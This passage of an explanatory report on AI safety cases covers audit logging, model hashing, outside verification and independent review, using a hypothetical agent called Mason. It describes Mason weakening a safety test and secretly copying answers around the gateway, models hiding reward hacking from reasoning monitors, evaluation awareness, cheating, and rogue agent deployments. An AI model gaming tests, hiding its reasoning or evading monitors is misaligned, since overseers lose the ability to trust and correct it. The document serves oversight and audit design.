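| Whether the tested system is the deployed one | The same fingerprints in the test report and the live log | Rerun a sample of recorded calls |
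| What the output went into | A list linking each output to the code, data, tests and decisions that used it | Follow the list from one faulty change |

### One gateway for every model call

A gateway is a service that every request to a model has to pass through. It checks who is asking and whether they have permission, and records the request and the reply. If Larkfield let each team keep its own logs instead, the auditor would have to find all the teams and rely on each one having remembered to keep logs. With a gateway, engineers can test whether the record of requests is complete by checking whether the machines that hold the weights accept requests from anywhere else.

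OpenAI announced Control Room, its central system for tracking and stopping research jobs, on 9 November 2026. It connects every research workload in which a model generates output. According to OpenAI, these workloads include training, evaluation and data processing. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the ID and rejects the request.

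This design suits systems that have no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so nobody can stop them by unplugging one machine. A job spread over a thousand machines still needs permission to continue, and Control Room can refuse it on all of them. An auditor may value the list of jobs even more than the ability to stop them, because a job missing from the list should be unable to run.

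According to 凤凰网科技, the rule that models stop if Control Room fails covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is still extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have a separate shutdown system. A safety case that relies on Control Room should therefore specify which of these it covers, and an auditor could test that coverage by starting an unregistered job.

A gateway also monitors only calls to the model. If Mason writes a script and leaves it running, refusing Mason's next request won't stop the script. The gateway's log will contain the command that started the script but not everything the script did, so the sandbox needs its own log and its own way of stopping programs. A gateway also can't control a stolen copy of the weights. If the gateway works 99.9% of the time and blocks all calls when it fails, staff will be without models for almost nine hours a year.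 Some of them will want an emergency route around it, and an auditor should ask about that route early.

### Identities and versions

Each agent needs its own identity, which the gateway issues when the agent starts and cancels when it finishes. The log should record who or what started the agent, for which task, and the permissions it had at the time, since these may have changed by the time of an audit. If an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get its own identity and no permission that its parent lacks.

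A name like "version 4.2" does not reliably identify a model, because someone can give the same name to a different file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Larkfield records the hash of the model's weights in both its test report and its live log, the auditor can check whether the two match. Google's conclusions about Gemini 3 Pro rested partly on tests of a similar earlier version. Comparing hashes would show that the two versions differ, but not whether the difference matters.

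Larkfield should also hash Mason's instructions, tools, monitor and sandbox settings, and the data it uses for tests. Each part needs its own hash, or correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would make Mason look like a new system.

A matching hash still doesn't prove that the file produced a particular reply. The auditor can check this by replaying the call, which means giving the same model the same input and comparing the replies. The replies often differ even when the model is the same, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A busy server keeps changing how it groups requests, which can change the order of addition and occasionally the model's next word. Deterministic inference fixes the order, so the same input and random settings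 always give the same output, but it is usually slower. If a different model had produced 1% of the recorded replies, and those replies differed from what the expected model would give, replaying 300 randomly chosen calls would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### A log that shows tampering

In a hash-linked log, each entry carries a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. A toy version with small numbers is easy to check by hand. Suppose Larkfield turns each entry into a three-digit number. To get the entry's link, it multiplies the previous link by 17, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. If the starting value is 500 and the first entry is 412, then

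17 × 500 + 412 = 8,912, so the first link is 912.

| Entry | Number | Original link | Link after someone changes entry 2 to 290 | Link after someone deletes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mason opens the safety test | 412 | 912 | 912 | 912 |
| 2. Mason removes the hardest questions | 275 | 779 | 794 | (none) |
| 3. Mason runs the shortened test | 638 | 881 | 136 | 142 |
| 4. Mason submits the change for review | 150 | 127 | 462 | 564 |

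Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 as "Mason corrects a spelling mistake", which has the number 290, but leaves the links alone. The auditor will calculate 794 where the log has 779. A more careful forger would recalculate every later link to make the log consistent, but it would then end in 462 instead of 127. If Larkfield had sent the original final link to the auditor that evening, the auditor would know that someone had changed the log. Deleting the entry and recalculating the links would give a final link of 564, which also doesn't match 127.

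Without that outside copy, anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from the beginning undetected. If Larkfield sends out the latest link every hour, a forger has up to an hour to alter new entries unnoticed, and Mason can complete about 417 tasks in that time. Sending it every minute reduces this to about seven tasks. The toy log has only 1,000 possible links, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that gives the right one. A real log needs a hash function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

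Suppose that Mason also copied the test's answers into a hidden file, using a connection that bypassed the gateway. Nothing recorded the copying, so the log still ends in 127 and passes every check. Hash links show that nobody has changed the entries since they were logged, but not that the entries were true or that the log is complete. This is one reason to have the gateway write the log instead of the agent.

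To find unrecorded actions, Larkfield needs to compare the log with records from other sources, much as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statements. These records could include network traffic, file changes and token counts taken from the processors themselves. If the processors generated 52 million tokens in a day and the gateway recorded 50 million, someone has to explain the other two million. But if the two counts normally differ by 1%, about 500,000 tokens a day could go unrecorded without raising suspicion. Comparing records also can't reveal an action that leaves no trace in any of them.

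### How long to keep records, and where outputs went

If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost all the evidence of the January break-in that it found in August, and most of the evidence about the contractors who worked without filters. Larkfield should keep Mason's transcripts for at least as long as anyone uses a system that Mason helped build or test. Five years would be a sensible minimum, since California already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their safety frameworks for that long.

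Storing the text costs very little. If each task leaves one megabyte of text, six months of Mason's work comes to about 1.8 terabytes, or $36 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. At the same size and price, Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost less than $10,000 a month. Larkfield could not afford to store the numbers the model computes internally as well. A model with 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers generates 3.2 megabytes per token. A task of 200,000 tokens would fill 640 gigabytes, and a full day's work would fill 6.4 petabytes. With deterministic inference, Larkfield can instead recalculate these numbers for any task that later looks suspicious, provided it has kept the model version, the exact inputs and the random settings.

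Once the auditor has confirmed that Mason weakened the test, Larkfield has to find out what relied on it. Suppose its records link the test to eleven evaluations, and two of those to decisions that gave a newer model wider permissions. Larkfield should reopen those two decisions and rerun all eleven evaluations. Without the links, it would have to doubt every evaluation since March.

Such a list can also become too long to be useful. If agents write much of a company's code, nearly everything the company makes will depend on some model's output, and tracing every line would make all of it suspect. Larkfield could instead record links at a few important points, such as when a change enters shared code, when data enters a training set and when a test result supports a decision.

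### Readable reasoning as a design choice

Reading a model's written reasoning is often the quickest way for an auditor to find out why the model did something. How informative that reasoning is depends partly on what the developer rewards and penalises in training.

In October 2026, Google reported an accidental demonstration of this in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In one small training run, which did not contribute to any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through an unintended shortcut) also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while hacking-related features of the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning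 was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentioned and missed the rest, its recall would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the monitor would miss about 46 of every 126 shortcuts at the end, compared with 11 of every 100 at the start. A team that counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

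One small run can't establish how strong the effect would be in a frontier model, but the finding is still a good reason to keep such penalties away from the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The finding also shows the value of old records, since Google made it by analysing an existing run.

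If developers leave the reasoning alone, it may contain offensive or dangerous material, and competitors could train their own models on it. A developer can deal with both problems by showing users a summary and keeping the original for auditors. It is harder to know whether reasoning that nobody penalised is complete. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model available in October, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A model with that much control might be able to leave a plan out of its reasoning.

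Larkfield should therefore record what the training process had access to, and should test each new version of Mason for this kind of control. If that access or the test results change, Larkfield needs to recheck any claim in the safety case that depends on a monitor reading Mason's reasoning.

### Letting outsiders check without handing over the model

Outsiders have less reason than Larkfield's managers to believe the company's records, and Larkfield has good reasons not to give outsiders its weights or its users' data. The simplest compromise is a secure review environment, a locked room or account where auditors can read records and query the model but can't take anything away. Companies can do this today, on terms they negotiate with the auditors. The auditors still have to trust that the company has shown them the real system.

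Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks developers can remove much of the need for that trust. Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that when a company publishes test results for a new model, outsiders can't confirm which system it tested or whether the transcript is complete. Software has a better practice, reproducible builds, which let anyone build a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published hash. AI models have no equivalent, so the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow.

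Tang proposes that developers publish a hash of every deployed version of a model and make its replies repeatable. They would run the published safety tests on hardware that keeps a complete record nobody can alter. They would place an identical copy of the deployed model in escrow and release it when conditions set in advance are met, for example when public models are at least as capable in every tracked area of risk. Anyone could then check the old hashes and transcripts.

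Publishing hashes takes little work, and developers could start now. A hash is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the developer to a file without revealing its contents. If the contents are easy to guess, such as "pass" or "fail", the developer has to add a long random string before hashing, or an outsider could hash both words and compare the results with the published hash. A published hash of a model's weights proves little until someone can examine the weights. Making the model's replies repeatable would help sooner, because an outsider could send the same questions every day and notice when the answers changed, unless the developer recognised the questions and treated them specially.

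Releasing old models is the weakest part of the plan. The conditions for release might not be met for years, and by then any harm would be done. Old weights may also contain private information from the training data. Still, a company that expects people to check its claims later has less reason to lie now. The escrow could also be opened to a few auditors instead of the public.

The proposal also needs protection against selective reporting. A model that fails a safety test half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs, and its developer could publish a complete, genuine transcript of a passing run. Developers should therefore register each run before it starts and account for every registered run afterwards.

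Researchers have already tested a commercial model inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Through a process called attestation, the chip signs a hash of its loaded code so that others can check the code before sending it secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used this method in August 2026 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. After AVERI and Google approved the code, the encrypted weights and test questions entered an enclave at Google. AVERI never received the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

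Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer that has seen them could train its next model on them. The pilot shows the method works for a small model answering prepared questions. An agent that uses tools for days would be harder to test this way because much of what it does happens outside the enclave. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a test in an enclave does not prove that customers receive the same model.

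A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need to trust the hardware. It lets a developer prove mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output, without revealing the weights. But making the proof takes far more computing than producing the output, so it is impractical for routine use on the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such proofs, along with recomputation and analog sensors. A sensor measuring a machine's power use, for example, might reveal computing missing from the log.

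| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still has to trust | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure review environment | Chosen records and the model's behaviour | That the developer shows the real system and full records | Usable now |
| Published hashes | That a file has not changed since a given date | That it was the right file | Usable now |
| Replay | That a stated model gives the recorded reply | Whoever holds the weights and runs the replay | Usable where inference is deterministic |
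| Attested hardware | Which code and model ran in a test | The chip's manufacturer, and that customers get the same model | Tried on a small commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a model with a given hash produced an output | That this is the model customers use | Research for the largest models |
| Physical sensors | Whether a machine did more work than its log shows | The sensors and whoever installed them | Research |

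In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls verifiable safety an early-stage field whose tools and rules are far from settled. Dong urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop it together without waiting for political trust. This is good advice for companies too, since competitors also have little reason to trust each other's claims.

Even with better tools, a complete record is dangerous to keep. Transcripts can contain customers' secrets, instructions for weapons and clues to what the monitor misses, and every auditor with access is another person a thief could bribe. Larkfield can reduce the danger by storing only hashes in the permanent log and keeping the transcripts elsewhere, each encrypted with its own key. If a customer has a right to have data deleted, Larkfield can destroy the key without breaking the chain of hashes. It can also arrange a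 day's hashes in a tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it. With 500,000 actions in the tree, Larkfield could show an auditor one action and prove it is in the tree by revealing only 19 other hashes.

For routine audits, the auditor could choose a few hundred transcripts at random and leave the rest sealed. This protects privacy well but is poor at finding rare sabotage. If one transcript in 10,000 contains an attempt, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. After an incident, the auditor will therefore need every record from the affected systems, even confidential ones. Larkfield should also not exempt its most sensitive projects from logging. It should keep its fullest records of that work and let very few people read them.

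## Having the case reviewed inside and outside the company

An auditor with complete records can establish what Mason did. Someone still has to judge whether Larkfield's safety case draws the right conclusions from those records, and the people who wrote the case are badly placed to do so. They know which answer their managers hope for and they chose the assumptions themselves, so they may miss a gap that someone new to the case would notice at once.

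### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct near one of the tanks.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ signed it off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the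 dangerous design, which was decades old, and prevented the crash.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, learned that these fitted, and announced that the numbers had to rise by two. The actual rule allowed any three increasing numbers. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, but people seldom tried a set they expected to fail. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it tested its reviewers only with malicious changes it expected them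 to catch. Leveson wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Safety-case practitioners accept much of this but blame how people use the method. Tim Kelly, who helped develop Goal Structuring Notation, complained in 2008 about safety cases written to make excuses for a finished design and others that sit unread on a shelf. He argues that an explicit case at least gives critics something definite to attack, unlike a pile of test reports. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but recommended shorter documents and the name "risk case", to remind authors to look for danger. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer was to make authors record defeaters. These are good replies to the charge that the format is at fault, but a clear structure doesn't help if the reviewers paid to challenge the case don't read it.

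The evidence that safety cases improve safety is weak, as Buhl and colleagues concede. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became a legal duty there in 1992, but that could be chance. If such disasters used to happen once every 20 years on average, there would be about an 18% chance of none in 34 years even if nothing had changed. Operators also improved their equipment and management after Piper Alpha, so safety cases were not the only cause of any improvement. Nobody has run a trial comparing operators that write safety cases with similar ones that don't. The best support for the method is the everyday observation that people find more mistakes in reasoning they can see, which helps only if somebody reviews the case.

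### Dissent inside the company

Larkfield can start by asking someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to write the strongest argument against approving Mason. That reviewer would probably begin by challenging the claim that Mason has at most a 0.0001 chance of getting the weights out by a route the case doesn't otherwise cover. Only one team searched for such routes, and the figure is a guess. The reviewer might recommend that a second team search independently and that Mason start with 40 engineers instead of 400.

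Appointing a dissenter can easily become a ritual in which a junior colleague raises a few mild points and the authors thank them. Larkfield can set up the job so that the dissent is harder to ignore. The board should choose the dissenter, since authors will tend to choose someone agreeable. The dissenter needs several weeks free of other work and access to the transcripts and logs behind the case, because a summary will leave out whatever the authors thought unimportant. The dissent should reach the head of research and the board unedited. The authors then have to answer each point in writing, and the head of research has to record which points changed the decision and why the others did not. Nobody whose project the dissent might delay should have a say in the dissenter's pay or promotion.

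A company can check whether its reviewers take the job seriously by looking at how often they object. Suppose one safety case in five has a serious flaw. A reviewer who rejects 80% of flawed cases and 10% of sound ones reduces the chance of a flaw in an approved case from 20% to about 5%. A reviewer who rejects 10% of flawed cases and 1% of sound ones reduces it only to 18.5%. The two reviewers' approvals look the same on paper. If Larkfield's dissenters have approved every project for two years, the company should give them a case with a known flaw and see whether they object.

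Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews some of the company's risk reports. It reviewed the 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic published the review alongside the report. The team also reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing an internal review is good practice because employees can see whether the company has softened their objections.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can quickly find inconsistencies in a long document at almost no cost. But Claude's favourable opinion is weak evidence that Claude models are trustworthy, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

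Employees may also know about problems that appointed dissenters have not found. During the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. This answer is mildly reassuring, and would be more reassuring if outsiders knew that staff use the whistleblowing channel for other matters.

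### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer doesn't depend on the company for promotion, but may depend on it for information, payment and permission to publish. The terms of these reviews vary widely, even between assessments by the same organisation.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Time | Companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, calls with staff | About ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
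| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | About a month | Anthropic redacted five passages of its own report, and METR assessed those redactions |
| Four companies (February to March 2026) | Their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | A one-month assessment window | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |
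| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (October 2026) | The internal version of the report only | Relatively lightweight | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Automated research section of the same report (November 2026) | Private report, internal measurements, interviews with researchers | About 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

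The pilot produced METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought some misaligned reasoning might be so simple and almost instinctive that the model would never need to write it down. It also gave little weight to exercises in which auditors had found faults that researchers planted in a model. Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a subtle one.

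METR's most useful step was to ask about the assumptions under the argument. It sent Anthropic a checklist of statements to confirm, including that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had read only the finished text could not have discovered this. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, who gave a broadly consistent account. The method is sound, but one interview is too small a sample. METR also could not directly verify some technical estimates.

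METR had stronger reservations about the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible, but raises two major objections. The reviewers thought that evaluation awareness and repeated cheating weakened the evidence that the model was aligned. They also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, since it relied mainly on a small survey of employees. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment.

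During that review, Anthropic told METR privately that a test it had published had methodological problems. In the test, Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but Anthropic said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

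METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This track record is reasonable evidence about the model, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with it based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's survey was small and loosely worded, and the company counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because later tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. A company that quoted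 only METR's agreement would wrongly imply that METR had accepted its argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less to work with in October, because they reviewed the August misalignment section from the internal report alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reading a report closely can expose weak reasoning but not false statements of fact. The reviewers of DeepMind's inability case faced the same limit because they worked mainly from published documents.

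### The verdict without the evidence

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

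In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording may have been accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the company was to the warning threshold of two, which is what a reader would most want to know.

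METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

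Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason also has some force as a safety argument, because publishing details that help other developers go faster would add to the danger being assessed. But the company also profits from the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

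Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, makes the best argument for publishing more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to verify or refute. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluator was any good. If evaluators published only their verdicts, companies could choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing.

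Her view is a problem for safety cases, because a reviewer who only checks the company's claims will miss any danger the company did not think to discuss. Still, specific claims help an investigator decide where to look, as METR's checklist did. A reviewer should check the claims and also keep some time for questions the company never raised. Where publication really would be dangerous, a second evaluator could see the same unredacted evidence and publish a separate verdict. A government could also demand the material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

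### Four companies at once

METR has also assessed several companies by building its own argument instead of reviewing theirs. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

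METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. Four months after the assessment ended, some 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages on their hidden board. That doesn't confirm METR's exact prediction, but METR was clearly examining the right kind of danger in the pilot.

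METR is unusually frank about the compromises it made. Any company could leave the pilot without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after a bad result. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided comparing the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central. It explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions. METR may have had to make these concessions to see the models at all, but because of them, nobody should treat the absence of criticism in the report as praise.

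### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

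Giving up the veto improves on the terms of the October review, but it may matter less than it seems if a company can still redact, because a report without its best evidence can be nearly as uninformative as one that is never published. The access could matter more, because embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to whoever they happen to meet, whereas METR interviewed a single employee to check the answers on its 2025 checklist.

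Working inside the company also makes it harder for reviewers to stay impartial, because people who share an office with engineers for a year come to like them and to see the deadlines as they do. To counter this, METR could rotate its team and have colleagues who never enter the building question its conclusions.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its other large partnership, with the consultancy Accenture, is hard to reconcile with that. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic says pooled or government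 funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one customer, so it may not be strictly dependent on Anthropic. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the people running the evaluation will know which findings would make it awkward to renew the contract. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, and it also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

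In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies similarly pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. "Partner" is a weak word, since a company could partner with an auditor who sees very little. The pledge's value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

### Whether reviews change anything

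The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, offers the broadest evidence so far. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

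Companies responded to at least 14% of the warnings, and may have responded to many more. The study counts a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix and credited the finding, so a developer that quietly blocked an attack the next day would count as having done nothing. The study also criticizes companies for not disclosing their fixes. If outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, a safety case can't use the review as evidence that the problem is gone.

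Reviews have changed some documents. Between drafts of METR's review of the pilot report, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic had dealt with them. Preparing for an outside review can also help, as when Anthropic found a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute was the main reason Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk.

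None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports is known to have stopped a launch. One reason is that METR agreed each time that the risk was low. Another is timing, since a company that has already released a model will find it easier to edit a report than to withdraw the product.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations after an accident, but the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days, saying what it will do and, if it refuses, why. Larkfield could similarly promise to answer every serious finding within 30 days and to let the reviewer publish both the finding and the reply. The public could then see if Larkfield hadn't replied, though a reply might still be inadequate.

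### Whether reviewers can keep up

METR's November review assessed Anthropic's models as they stood 16 weeks before publication. If the company is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that delay allows as much progress as 32 weeks once did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that by early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who neither worked on METR's study nor saw the unredacted version, thought the company had already met it. The argument about whether the July models had crossed a warning line was becoming outdated.

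Reviewing each model from scratch can't keep pace with such frequent replacements. If a review takes 12 weeks and Larkfield replaces Mason's model every eight, the published review will always describe a model the company has already replaced. METR designed its four-company assessment around companies instead of individual models so that it can repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of product launches. Embedded evaluators could save more time, since they would already know the systems and need to examine only what had changed.

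Reviewers can also use AI to read transcripts and check calculations, and they will have to if developers' agents produce more work than people can read. Using the developer's own model for this raises the same problem as relying on Claude's opinion of Claude. A model from a different company would help, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

The surest remedy is for the company to wait for the review, because a reviewer who can only comment after a system is in use will always be too slow for a company that is getting faster. If Larkfield wants 400 engineers to start using Mason on 1 February, it could give the outside reviewer the draft case and the records in early November, and postpone the start if the reviewer has not finished.

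### Judging a review

Readers learn very little from being told only that "independent experts reviewed the safety case." These questions should help them judge how much weight to give the review.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer, and who pays? | The board, a regulator or a shared fund | The authors chose, or the reviewer hopes for more work from the company |
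| What did the reviewer see? | The model, raw transcripts and staff of the reviewer's own choosing | Only the document under review |
| Did the reviewer look for danger independently? | The reviewer ran tests or pursued questions that the authors had not raised | All the evidence came from the authors |
| When did the review finish? | Before the decision, with time to change it | After people were already using the model |
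| Who could block or edit the findings? | Nobody could block them, and the reviewer says which redactions matter | The company had a veto or could withdraw silently |
| Does the reviewer accept the argument as well as the conclusion? | The reviewer gives a separate judgement on each | The company quotes only "risk is low" |
| What happened to the objections? | Each has a written answer and a date for any repair | Nobody outside can find out |
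| Has this reviewer ever said no? | Yes, and the company changed its plans | Every case has passed |
| Does the review cover the system in use today? | The recorded hashes match | The company has since changed the model, its tools or its permissions |

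## Deciding whether to proceed and when to reopen the case

By 1 February, Larkfield's head of research should have the safety case, the internal dissent and the outside review. She can approve Mason as proposed, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. She should also write down which claims persuaded her. If one of them later turns out to be false, somebody will have to work out whether the decision still stands.

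### Who decides, and what to do about missing evidence

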